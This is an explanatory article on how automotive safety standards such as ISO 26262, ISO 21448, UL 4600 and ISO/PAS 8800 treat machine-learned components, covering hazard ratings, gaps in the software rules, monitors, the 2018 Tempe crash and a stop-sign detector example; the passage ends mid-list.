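# What automotive safety standards demand of machine-learned components, their training data and language models that write safety documents

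## What do the car safety standards ask for, and how do they fit together?

Automotive safety standards set out how carmakers and their suppliers should design, test and document the parts of a vehicle that could hurt someone. Some of the software that now helps to steer and brake many cars learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Four documents bear most directly on such software. ISO 26262, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), covers electronics and software that malfunction. ISO 21448 covers functions that are dangerous even when they work as built. UL 4600, an American standard, calls for makers of autonomous vehicles to provide a structured argument that the vehicle is safe. ISO/PAS 8800, the newest of the four, adapts the two ISO standards to artificial intelligence.

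### Components that learn from examples

In ordinary car software, a programmer writes explicit rules, such as sounding a warning if the radar detects an object less than four seconds away. It is much harder to write a rule that picks out a pedestrian in a camera image. So engineers collect thousands of images, people mark the pedestrians in them, and a training program adjusts the numbers inside a neural network (a long chain of simple calculations) until its output comes close to the marks. The result is a learned component, a part of the vehicle's software whose behaviour comes from training on data. Its performance on the road depends on how well it handles new images, both those similar to the training images and those unlike them.

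Developers divide their data into three sets, because a network tested on the images it was trained on could score well by memorising the answers. They use the training data to adjust the network's parameters, and the validation data to compare versions of the network and decide when to stop training. They keep the test data unused until the end, then use them to estimate how the finished network will do on new images. Each time a developer picks a version because it did well on the validation data, those data become weaker evidence of how it will do elsewhere.

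Safety engineers and machine-learning engineers use slightly different names for datasets. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents an open-source pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs in a simulator, along with a complete safety case for its learned part. The work follows a method from the University of York that distinguishes development data, internal test data and verification data. The verification data must not have influenced the training in any way. The word "validation" can confuse people who move between the two fields, because machine-learning engineers use it for a dataset for choosing a model, while in ISO 21448 it means the search for dangerous situations that nobody has thought of yet.

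SMIRK is a useful example because it is small enough to follow. A radar detects an object that the car will hit within four seconds. A neural network then checks the latest camera image for a pedestrian, a second trained model checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a few hand-written rules filter out physically implausible detections, such as flying pedestrians. If all these checks pass, the car brakes at full power. Borg and colleagues required the recognition component to identify pedestrians within 80 m with 93% accuracy and to miss no more than 7% of them within 50 m. These targets are for ideal conditions: a rural road in clear daylight, no other traffic, a top speed of 70 km/h and at most one pedestrian. Engineers call such a set of conditions the operational design domain (ODD). The specification therefore allows some errors even within the ODD and with every part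 working.

### Which standard owns which failure

ISO 26262, first published in 2011 and revised in 2018, covers functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. It would apply, for example, if a car with automatic braking hit a pedestrian because the camera's electronics had died or a programming mistake had frozen the image. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) defines the terms safety engineers use. A fault is an abnormal condition, such as a cracked solder joint; an error is a value that differs from the true or specified one; and a failure occurs when the unit no longer does what it should. ISO 26262 covers both random hardware failures, such as a chip wearing out, and systematic failures, which come from a mistake in design or code that is present in every car of the series.

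Now suppose the camera, wiring and computer all worked, but the network did not recognise the pedestrian. ISO 26262 barely covers this case, because its published scope excludes the "nominal performance" of electronic systems, meaning how well they do their job when nothing is wrong with them. The case falls under ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF, 2022), which addresses the risk that remains when nothing has broken. Its introduction names machine learning as an area where such risks are particularly relevant, and expressly assigns the weaknesses of AI-based algorithms to ISO 21448.

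In the standard, ISO calls these weaknesses functional insufficiencies and distinguishes insufficiencies of specification from insufficiencies of performance. For example, SMIRK's requirements cover only upright pedestrians, so a person lying on the road would expose an insufficiency of specification. If the network missed a standing person, that would be an insufficiency of performance. The triggering condition is the circumstance that turns the weakness into an accident, such as glare or an unusual coat.

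The division between ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 is partly a convention. A network that misses pedestrians in unusual coats does so in every car of the series, much as a programming mistake would, and ISO concedes that functional insufficiencies could be read as systematic faults. The separation is practical, because ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and guards against departures from it, while the measures in ISO 21448 address the possibility that the function itself is unsafe. Neither standard covers deliberate attacks. *Developments in ISO 26262* (Ward, 2024), written for the engineering firm HORIBA MIRA, assigns them to a third standard, ISO/SAE 21434 on cybersecurity.

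ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, builds on both ISO standards. According to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), it tailors or extends ISO 26262 for AI systems that malfunction and extends ISO 21448 for those that perform inadequately without malfunctioning. For errors like the overlooked pedestrian, it adds a model of how they arise, a method for deriving safety requirements for the AI system, and guidance on managing data. It also covers some components that ISO 21448 leaves out, such as an engine control unit that uses AI to improve its performance. It leaves hazard analysis to the older standards. ISO also states that the document gives no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI methods. Language models that draft safety documents are tools of this kind.

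ISO/PAS 8800 centres on an assurance argument that each project has to build for itself. It deliberately gives few detailed instructions because, ISO explains, AI has so many uses and changes so quickly that no list of process or product requirements could guarantee an acceptably low risk.

The remaining kind of trouble arises when the sensor is sound and the network did well in its tests, but nobody can explain why those tests justify putting the car on the road. UL 4600 addresses this gap with requirements for a safety case. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular application in a specified environment. The standard was first published in 2020, and the third edition added trucks in March 2023. It prescribes no technology,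 and UL says it sets no pass/fail criteria or acceptable level of risk. The scope text in GlobalSpec's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) calls the standard's requirements "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case.

UL 4600 covers products that operate without human supervision, so it would apply to pedestrian braking in a driverless taxi but not to SMIRK, which only assists a driver. However, a maker of driver assistance that has good test results but no safety argument still has a problem under the ISO documents. Part 10 of ISO 26262, a volume of guidance from ISO (2018), discusses how to interpret and develop safety cases, and ISO/PAS 8800 devotes a clause to assurance arguments.

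### How binding the documents are

The four standards are voluntary unless a contract or regulation makes them binding. Businesses commonly use voluntary standards in contracts to define performance, as the Penn Program on Regulation (2022) explains, and US federal and state agencies have made tens of thousands of provisions from such standards mandatory by incorporating them into regulations by reference. A small supplier of camera software may therefore have to follow ISO 26262, even though no statute mentions it, because the carmaker has written it into the purchase contract.

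PAS stands for "publicly available specification", a document that ISO issues quickly to meet an urgent market need. It requires consensus within a working group or an outside organisation, and within six years ISO must either turn it into a full international standard or withdraw it. The deadline for ISO/PAS 8800 is December 2030. ISO 21448 also began as a PAS, in 2019, and became a full standard in 2022. Despite the name, ISO charges 227 Swiss francs for the 172-page ISO/PAS 8800, whereas UL lets anyone who registers read UL 4600 online for free.

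ISO 26262 is the best established of the four. Ward calls it the "go-to standard" for safety-related vehicle electronics and says industry has nearly twenty years of experience with it. He also complains that its users have "tick box" habits and forget that it mostly specifies what to achieve, not how. The standard is being revised, and ISO opened a twelve-week ballot on a draft of the new Part 8 on 14 October 2026.

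### From a hazard to a requirement

ISO 26262 arranges development in a V, which ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) gives as the reference model for the whole series. Engineers work down the left arm from the whole vehicle to the system, then to its hardware and software, writing more detailed requirements at each level. At the bottom they build the parts and write the code. They then work up the right arm, testing the small units, the assembled system and finally the vehicle, and checking each level against the requirements on the opposite arm. The scheme depends on the requirements at the top left, which come from the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA).

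A HARA begins by defining the system, which the standard calls the item, and its boundaries. Engineers then ask how each function could go wrong. In *Functional Safety Assessment Of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System*, a study for the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, Brewer, Becker and colleagues (2018) checked every function against seven prompts, including loss of function, more than intended, incorrect direction and not requested. Engineers also consider the driving situation, because a brake that locks is far more dangerous on a wet motorway than in a car park. The team drew up 48 driving scenarios for lane centring and 201 for conventional hydraulic brakes. A hazard combined with a driving situation is a hazardous event, which engineers rate on three scales.

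Severity (S) measures harm on a scale from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Brewer and colleagues reproduce one of the standard's methods, which rates an event S3 when there is more than a 10% chance of an injury in the two worst grades of a medical injury scale.

Exposure (E) rates how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous, from E0 (incredible) to E4 (high probability). *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) glosses it as "likelihood", but exposure does not measure how often the component breaks.

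Controllability (C) grades how well the people involved, including passengers and passers-by as well as the driver, can avoid the harm by reacting in time. It runs from C0, controllable in general, to C3, difficult or impossible to control.

The three ratings lead to an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A, the lowest, to D, the highest, or else to QM, for "quality management". Engineers look the result up in this table, which Brewer and colleagues reprint from the standard:

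| Severity | Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E2 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E3 | QM | QM | A |
| S1 | E4 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S2 | E2 | QM | QM | A |
| S2 | E3 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E4 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E1 | QM | QM | A |
| S3 | E2 | QM | A | B |
| S3 | E3 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E4 | B | C | D |

*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes a shortcut, which is to add the three numbers. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower, or a zero on any scale, gets no ASIL. Of the 36 combinations in the table, half are QM and only one is D.

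The ASIL letter determines how much work is required. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) describes it as a degree of rigour and gives an example from the rules on handling software errors. At ASIL C, the standard highly recommends only graceful degradation, in which the system shuts down functions in an orderly way when something fails. At ASIL D, it also calls for independent parallel redundancy. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* places an airbag that fires without cause at D, the loss of a front or rear camera at B, and the failure of both rear lights at A.

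A single rating can move an event from ASIL B to ASIL D, as a case from industry shows. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 hazard analyses of one malfunction, unintended drive force. In one analysis, a car is slowing down at an urban junction, at 40 km/h, while a vulnerable road user crosses 33 m ahead. The experts rated exposure E4, severity S3 and controllability C1, which add up to 8 and make the event ASIL B. A language model gave the same exposure and severity ratings but chose C3, which raises the sum to 10 and makes the event ASIL D. Wu and colleagues think the model gave too much weight to how bad the collision would be and too little to the room the driver had to prevent it. At a steady 40 km/h, a car takes about three seconds to cover 33 m, and this one was already slowing.

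The model's answer starts to look reasonable for a vehicle without a driver. According to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, the controllability rating will generally rise to C3 from level 3 upwards on the industry's 0-to-5 scale of driving automation. Brewer and colleagues found no clear guidance on this in the standard and adopted C3 for levels 4 and 5, since some of those vehicles may have no steering wheel or pedals. The same crossing would then be rated ASIL D, even if the road, speed and malfunction were unchanged.

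After rating the event, engineers write a safety goal for it, a top-level requirement that states the aim without specifying the technology. For the junction, the goal might be that the car shall not accelerate without a command. A goal that covers several hazards takes the highest ASIL among them. Engineers then derive functional safety requirements from the goal, such as detecting the fault, warning the driver and reaching a safe state in time. These requirements inherit the goal's ASIL at each step down the V.

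Safety goals can conflict, as they do in automatic braking for pedestrians. In their HARA for SMIRK, Borg and colleagues found two hazards: the system may miss a pedestrian, or it may brake hard for one who is not there. They judged the missed pedestrian more severe but highly controllable, because the driver can still brake, whereas the driver has practically no chance of controlling phantom braking. For illustration, if both hazards have exposure E4, a missed pedestrian with severity S3 and controllability C1 gets ASIL B, while phantom braking with S2 and C3 gets ASIL C. The less severe hazard can therefore get the stricter rating, and making the network more sensitive to pedestrians will tend to make phantom braking more frequent.

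The same table can also take a hazardous event out of the safety process by rating it QM, which means that the maker's ordinary quality management is enough and ISO 26262 adds no safety requirement. *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020) quotes the rule that every hazardous event with an ASIL must have a safety goal. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) adds that engineers formulate goals only for events that they did not class as QM, and that all later safety requirements derive from those goals. A rating that is too high wastes money, and the people who have to do the extra work have every reason to question it, whereas a wrong QM creates no extra work and so gives nobody that reason. In the junction example, a team could make this mistake by judging the situation rare and writing E2 instead of E4. The sum would drop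 to 6 and the event would leave the safety process, although the person crossing the road would be in just as much danger. The standard requires engineers to verify the HARA itself, but if they miss the error there, the tests on the right arm of the V are unlikely to reveal it, because they check the product against its safety requirements and nobody wrote any for this event.

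## Why does a trained neural network not fit ISO 26262's software rules?

Refining a safety goal eventually produces some requirements for software, and Part 6 of ISO 26262 governs how to meet them. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2018) follows the same V as the rest of the series. Going down the V, engineers write software safety requirements, design an architecture, and then design and code the software units, the smallest pieces that can be tested separately. Going back up, they verify the units, integrate them and test the complete software.

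For many of these steps, the standard has a table that rates methods as highly recommended (++), recommended (+) or neutral (o) at each ASIL. A team may substitute another method if it gives a rationale, and may leave a requirement unmet if its justification for doing so passes an evaluation. Part 6 therefore does not prohibit neural networks. But many of its methods only make sense for a program written by a person, and a team using a network has to find its own justification for each one that does not apply.

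### Examples in place of a specification

Part 6 assumes that the safety requirements are complete, an assumption that Rick Salay, Rodrigo Queiroz and Krzysztof Czarnecki examine in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*. On the left side of the V model, engineers check each refinement against its specification, so they can trace a piece of code back to a requirement and the requirement back to a hazard. This works for a warning that sounds when an object is less than four seconds away, because the rule covers every possible radar reading, including untested ones.

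Nobody knows how to write such a rule for recognising a pedestrian. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) try defining a pedestrian as an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing up. This definition fits many pedestrians but leaves out a person in a wheelchair. It also relies on other vague concepts, since a leg is no easier to define in pixels than a pedestrian.

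Developers therefore supply examples instead. A training set covers a finite number of cases, with no guarantee about the rest, and it may include few of the dangerous ones because they are rare. Successful training does not count as verification, because training fits the network to those same examples. In SMIRK, the emergency-braking system described earlier, engineers could trace a hazard to the requirement to miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 m, but they could not trace that requirement to particular numbers inside the network.

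That 7% is hard to reconcile with Part 6's rules on unit testing. As Salay and Czarnecki read them, every failed test case is serious at every ASIL and needs careful assessment. Engineers accept a very low failure rate in hardware because they cannot prevent all random failures, but a programmer can correct any software error that a test reveals. A network that just meets SMIRK's target could miss 70 out of 1,000 pedestrians in a test. Its developers cannot simply correct those 70 cases, because retraining can change the network's answers elsewhere. Even retraining on the same data may produce a different network, which makes it hard to reuse an earlier safety assessment.

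### Weights in place of readable code

Part 6 also relies on people reading the software. It calls for programming languages that are clearly and unambiguously defined and that support modular, structured programs. It gives MISRA C, a widely used set of coding rules, as an example of suitable guidelines. Other rules discourage recursion and limit pointers, partly so that reviewers can follow the code in a walk-through or inspection.

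A network's behaviour is determined mostly by its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The code that runs the network is the same whether the network recognises pedestrians well or badly, so reviewers could read all of it and find nothing wrong. Some methods explain a network's answers, for instance by highlighting the parts of an image that influenced them most. Salay and Czarnecki accept such explanations as evidence only if they reflect how the network reached its answer. They reject explanations that a system has learned to give because people would find them natural. They also want engineers to check why a network passed a test, since it might have relied on something irrelevant, such as the average brightness of the image.

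Reviewers also need software units small enough to understand. In an end-to-end design, a single network turns camera images into steering commands, without separate components for finding the lane and planning a path. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* concludes that software units in the usual sense no longer exist in such a design. Analysts may find parts of the trained network that seem to have distinct functions, but retraining on slightly different data can rearrange them.

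### Code coverage

Part 6 requires engineers to measure how much of the code their tests exercise. The simplest measure, statement coverage, counts the statements that ran at least once. Branch coverage counts the outcomes of each decision, and the stricter MC/DC checks whether each condition in a decision can change the result on its own. If the tests never reach some branch, either a test is missing or the program contains a function nobody specified.

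A typical network performs the same multiplications and additions for every image, so one photograph of an empty road can execute nearly every line of the program. Tests could therefore achieve almost full statement coverage without including a pedestrian. Salay and Czarnecki point to substitutes such as neuron coverage, which records how many of the network's internal units the tests activate. But a neuron often has no agreed meaning, unlike a branch in a program, which corresponds to a decision somebody wrote down, so it is unclear what a tester should conclude from an inactive one. They also propose that engineers show that the data cover the range of possible inputs, with more examples where the risk is higher. This seems to me a more useful measure of what matters on the road.

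### How much of Part 6 carries over

In their 2017 analysis, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki counted 75 software techniques in Part 6, of which 34 apply to individual units. They assumed that developers would use machine learning only inside units and connect the units with ordinary code. They sorted the 34 techniques by whether a team could use them on a network unchanged, adapt them or not use them. Testing at boundary values carries over unchanged because it doesn't depend on how the component works inside. So does fault injection, in which testers deliberately break something, such as a link in the network. A walk-through would need adaptation. A rule against using one variable name for several purposes has no counterpart in a network.

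About 40% of the unit-level techniques fell into the last group. Many highly recommended techniques carried over, but mostly at the lower ASILs, where the risk is lower. The percentage is a rough guide because a naming rule counts as much as a formal proof.

The 2018 report went through every requirement in Part 6 and counted 83 methods. It estimated how much verification (checking a design or implementation against its specification) and testing would remain if engineers had no specification, or no implementation that people can interpret. In the scores below, a highly recommended method counts twice as much as a recommended one, and each score is an average over the four ASILs.

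| Situation | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but an interpretable implementation | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but no interpretable implementation | 26% | 97% |

A pedestrian detector usually lacks both. Salay and Czarnecki give no score for that case, but the score cannot exceed the lower figure in each column, which is 26% for verification and 52% for testing.

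Both analyses used the 2011 edition of ISO 26262. The second edition, which appeared four months after the longer report, keeps the criteria for programming languages and the same sequence from requirements to units. The basic mismatch therefore remains, though the exact counts may have changed.

The two works give much the same advice. Engineers should program any function they can specify completely. For other functions, they should write a partial specification and add requirements for the data. For pedestrian detection, for example, they could specify that a pedestrian is less than 8 feet (2.4 m) tall and that moving a pedestrian slightly to the right in an image should not change the answer. Such partial specifications apply to an unlimited number of images, and engineers can use them to check the training data, guide the training or reject implausible outputs on the road. But they do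 little to prevent missed pedestrians, since a network that always answered "no pedestrian" would satisfy both examples.

*An Analysis of ISO 26262* also advises against end-to-end networks and suggests that the standard state the purpose of each technique instead of prescribing its details. For example, instead of setting a rule about variable names, the standard would require accepted ways of making an implementation clearer. For high ASILs, the paper says better training data is unlikely to reduce errors enough, and it calls for redundancy.

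### What later work has added

In *Bridging the Gap between ISO 26262 and Machine Learning* (2020), Serna, Diemert and colleagues matched techniques from the research literature to the phases of the V-model. They found many individual techniques but little guidance on combining them to support a standard such as ISO 26262.

ISO/PAS 8800 now provides some of that guidance. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study on estimating a battery's charge, ISO/PAS 8800 covers the trained model and the AI system around it, while ISO 26262 continues to cover the vehicle function as a whole, the conventional parts and the processing before and after the model. In SMIRK, the network would fall under ISO/PAS 8800 and the hand-written rule against flying pedestrians under Part 6 of ISO 26262.

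ISO/PAS 8800 addresses this mismatch in two annexes: Annex C, a seven-page analysis of the gaps in ISO 26262 for machine learning, and Annex F, three pages on identifying software units in systems based on neural networks. The choice of unit matters because Part 6 of ISO 26262 applies its design rules and tests to units. If the whole network is one unit, it may be far too complex to review. If each layer is a unit, engineers would have to specify what each layer should do, which they usually cannot. ISO labels both annexes "informative", meaning that they offer guidance but impose no requirements.

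*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes that ISO/PAS 8800 shifts attention from the implementation to the data and tools. That is sensible because a network's weights are unreadable, but it does not settle what an ASIL means for a network. *Safety Integrity of Machine Learning in Automotive Software* (2025), from Volkswagen's software company CARIAD, argues that ISO 26262 has no life-cycle phases or test methods for machine learning, and that ISO/PAS 8800 does not define how an AI system should achieve an ASIL. A developer building a sign detector to ASIL B therefore cannot look up what would have to change for ASIL D.

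CARIAD's Emil Gracić and Gregor Pawelke propose adding three phases: preparing the data, training the model and deploying it. Each phase must deliver certain properties, such as robustness and the ability to handle uncertainty. They give each test method a "rigor" value based on how effectively it establishes those properties, an idea taken from the general industrial safety standard IEC 61508. More effective methods lead to a higher ASIL. Iyenghar's *Bridging Gaps in ISO 26262 for Testing Machine Learning (ML) Systems* (2025) presents an approach from a journal paper she wrote with Gracić and Pawelke, so it is not independent support for that approach.

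Development teams at Volkswagen already use the CARIAD concept, and one developer reports that it helped find gaps in the data selected for a model. Neither shows that a network with a higher rigor score causes fewer dangerous errors. The ASILs for conventional software also rest on the assumption that more rigorous work leads to safer products, but carmakers have long experience with that assumption for written code and much less for networks.

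### Monitors and fallbacks

The main workaround is to give the safety requirement to a conventional component that checks the network's output or takes over from it, and to develop that component to the required ASIL. ISO 26262's procedure for such arrangements, ASIL decomposition, lets sufficiently independent elements share a safety requirement so that one of them can have a lower rating.

*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes a monitor of this kind, called FAME, which developers generate from formal specifications. It keeps an AI component's output within a predefined safe range. Assessors can verify the monitor under ISO 26262 even though the network remains opaque. But the monitor protects only against failures that its specifications cover, and developers used a network in the first place because they lacked a complete specification.

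Salay and Czarnecki show when a conventional component can meet a safety requirement without relying on a neural network. Suppose a car uses a network to recognise pedestrians so that it can avoid them. Engineers could replace the safety requirement with a stricter one, to avoid all obstacles, and meet it with radar or laser sensors and ordinary code. The network could then improve the car's driving within the limits set by the obstacle detector. This fails if a collision is unavoidable and the car has to know which of two obstacles is a person.

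Another arrangement uses a cautious fallback when the network's confidence is low. For example, the car could then treat any object less than 8 feet tall as a pedestrian. The fallback is not triggered if the network gives a wrong output with high confidence, and Salay and Czarnecki warn that one common measure of confidence becomes less reliable for rare inputs.

A monitor must therefore detect the danger without relying on the network, which is difficult for pedestrian braking. SMIRK's radar can detect an object but does not determine whether it is a pedestrian. A monitor that braked for every radar detection would catch many of the people the network missed, but it would also cause more phantom braking. SMIRK's existing checks can prevent braking for an implausible detection, but they cannot recover a pedestrian the network missed. The check for unfamiliar images can also cause a miss,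 because the car will not brake if a real pedestrian looks too different from the training data.

Comparing the network's output with that of a second network, which has a different design and different training data, would reveal some errors, although both might miss the same unusual pedestrian. But Part 6 fits the second network no better than the first, so adding it would bring back the problem that the monitor was supposed to solve.

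### The third edition

ISO is now revising ISO 26262. UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicted that the new edition would tailor Part 6 to machine learning, extend an annex on configuration to cover it and include guidelines for handling training data. In July 2026, *Automotive Standards Update* (2026), from the consultancy Omnex, still listed the validation of machine learning, including training data and "neural net drift", among the gaps for the committees to address.

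Part 6 appears to be behind Part 8, whose draft is already out for ballot. DIN's *Road vehicles* (2024), a project entry from the German standards body, lists Part 6 as a working draft, an earlier stage, with work starting on 21 October 2024. According to Omnex, Part 6 drew the most comments, about 300. Omnex expected the ballot drafts in late 2027 and publication in the second quarter of 2028, but these dates are uncertain because Part 8 reached its ballot a year ahead of that timetable. The 2018 version of Part 6, which ISO confirmed in 2024 and now marks "to be revised", remains current until the new edition appears.

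The new draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2026) still excludes nominal performance from its scope. If the revised Part 6 does too, cases where a network misses a pedestrian will still fall mainly under ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800.

Detailed rules for machine learning may end up outside ISO 26262. On 7 October 2026, ISO registered *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026), which will define the terms for a new ISO 8800 series. Part 2 will set general requirements and an AI safety life cycle, and ISO plans to leave more detailed requirements for particular methods, such as machine learning, to later parts. The committee responsible for AI safety in vehicles also began a technical report on 2 June 2026, according to DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* (2026). The report could help developers compare networks, but ISO technical reports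 contain no requirements, so a binding answer to CARIAD's question about ASILs would have to come from one of the standards.

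## How do ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 judge a component that works as built?

Under ISO 21448, engineers look for the circumstances that make a working function dangerous, then argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO/PAS 8800 applies the same approach to the learned component, for which engineers must write testable requirements.

### From a weakness to a crash

ISO 21448 describes an accident without a malfunction as a chain of causes. In one example (ISO, 2022), a car's emergency braking system mistakes a road sign on a motorway for a vehicle ahead. The functional insufficiency is the poor accuracy of the recognition software, and the triggering condition is whatever makes this sign look like a vehicle. Together they produce a wrong output, which ISO calls an output insufficiency. The car then brakes for no reason, which is the hazardous behaviour. Whether anyone gets hurt depends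 on the rest of the scene, such as whether a lorry is following closely, and on whether the people involved can still react.

Some accidents involve two weaknesses. Suppose a driver-assistance system sometimes steers wrongly on motorways, and a camera that should detect an inattentive driver sometimes fails. An accident then requires a triggering condition for each weakness and an inattentive driver. ISO treats this inattention as reasonably foreseeable misuse, which the manufacturer has to take into account.

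A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how such a chain can run. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system hit a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. A human operator sat behind the wheel to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists how the system classified the woman as the car approached:

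| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
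| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the classification changed, the system discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not infer that she was crossing the road. It also never classified her as a pedestrian, and it could predict a crossing away from a crosswalk only from a person's movement and only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. When it detected the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for one second because Uber wanted to avoid hard braking for false alarms. Even after that second it did not brake hard, because Uber had designed it to do so only if it could prevent the collision entirely, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

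The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. In ISO 21448's terms, discarding the earlier positions and suppressing the brakes were insufficiencies of specification, because Uber had designed the system to do both. The unstable classification was a performance insufficiency. The triggering condition was a person walking a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk. The NTSB did not use these terms, and the standard's forerunner appeared only in 2019.

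A correct prediction 2.6 seconds before impact would probably have been early enough for the car to stop. Based on the speeds in the NTSB data, the car was about 50 m from the point of impact at that moment and needed about 42 m to stop within the system's own braking limits.

The NTSB nevertheless named the operator as the probable cause, because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. An attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The NTSB also found that Uber had not adequately managed the risk from the system's known limitations. The company had cut the crew from two operators to one and rarely checked how operators behaved. The operator's inattention therefore closely resembled the foreseeable misuse in ISO 21448.

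### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four areas by whether they are known and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. The aim is to shrink both hazardous areas. Engineers can test the known hazardous scenarios and change the function to handle them. They first have to find the unknown hazardous ones, for instance through long test drives or simulation. Borg and colleagues explain that once found, these become known hazardous scenarios. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) points out that an area's size represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. Fixing one common scenario can therefore improve safety more than finding a hundred rare ones.

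Developers may also leave a scenario out of the analysis because they made a convenient assumption. In UL Solutions' *SOTIF Analysis of Machine Learning Models in Autonomous vehicles*, the safety engineer Kaushik Madala says engineers tend to assume that pedestrians never cross a highway, although about 18% of US pedestrian deaths happen on freeways and highways. In Tempe, four signs near the crash site told pedestrians not to cross, which suggests that the city expected some people to try. Madala adds that what engineers know is not automatically built into the vehicle. Everyone at Uber presumably knew about jaywalking, but that did not protect the woman in Tempe.

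Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, summarise the standard's process. Engineers specify the function and its operational design domain, identify hazards, and evaluate severity, exposure and controllability, as in a HARA. Unless a hazard falls into the lowest class for severity or controllability, they look for the insufficiencies and triggering conditions that could cause it and estimate how likely it is. They then test the known scenarios, search for unknown ones and evaluate the residual risk. If the risk is too high at any step, they modify the system and repeat the analysis. They might improve a sensor, restrict the function or hand control back to the driver.

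Where ISO 26262 would assign an ASIL to a hazard, ISO 21448 requires an acceptance criterion, such as a limit of one accident per so many kilometres, taken from traffic statistics. Engineers also set a validation target, a test result that would be evidence that the car meets the criterion, such as an endurance run of so many hours without hazardous behaviour. ISO leaves the numbers open, and its examples use the placeholders "X km" and "Y hour". *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) counts 16 suggested methods for evaluating residual risk but finds no figures for how many hazardous scenarios may remain or how probable they may be. The standard defines a risk as unreasonable if it is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts". Two manufacturers could therefore follow the same process and accept different risks.

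ISO 21448 has only a short passage specifically on machine learning. In the 2021 draft from ISO, this is Annex D.2, "Implications for machine learning", which is about six pages long and informative rather than binding. The forerunner from ISO (2019) had an annex on "off-line training", meaning training done before the software goes into use. According to ISO, ISO/PAS 8800 takes up the concepts in Annex D.2 and adds guidance on analysing the weaknesses of machine learning and producing evidence for the safety argument.

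### The AI safety lifecycle

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) lists what ISO/PAS 8800 requires in each phase of development. BSI, the British standards body, published this example by Richard Hawkins, a safety researcher at the University of York.

Developers start with the input space, the range of inputs that the component has to handle. It covers situations on the road, such as weather and types of sign, and the form of the data, such as image resolution. Developers then write AI safety requirements. Each one must trace back to a vehicle-level requirement, an assumption or critical scenario, or a possible cause of a functional insufficiency. If the component meets its requirements in only part of the input space, developers must report this to the team responsible for the whole vehicle.

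In the design phase, developers have to give reasons why the chosen AI method can meet the requirements. They also add measures against the errors that remain, and check whether differences between the development computers and the computer in the car could affect safety.

Verification must provide evidence that the component meets its requirements and confidence that it does nothing unintended. Every test case needs a pass/fail criterion. Developers derive the test cases with methods from Part 6 of ISO 26262, including boundary value analysis, one of the techniques that carry over to neural networks. They then validate the component as part of the larger system.

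The last phase covers the car's time on the road, including retraining and renewed approval. Developers repeat the phases because a weakness found in testing or in service may call for new requirements, a different design or more data.

### A detector for stop signs

Hawkins applies one round of this lifecycle to a single component, a network that finds road signs in camera images for an automated vehicle. The network was trained on pictures from German roads. Software first cleans up each image and may reject unusable ones. The network then draws a box around each sign and labels it. Other parts of the system combine these results with other information to track where the signs are.

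The analysis starts at the vehicle level, with the number of stop signs that the car may miss per 1,000 miles. Together with the number of signs the car is likely to pass, this gives an acceptable probability of missing any one sign. But the network judges individual frames, and the camera records many frames of each sign. The system's architect therefore has to decide how many detections the car needs before it acts, and how far from the sign it needs them. The result is three safety requirements:

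- The network must detect stop signs on the car's planned path, in their correct location, in 95% of the frames in which a sign is within 80 m.
- Where there is no stop sign, it "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame".
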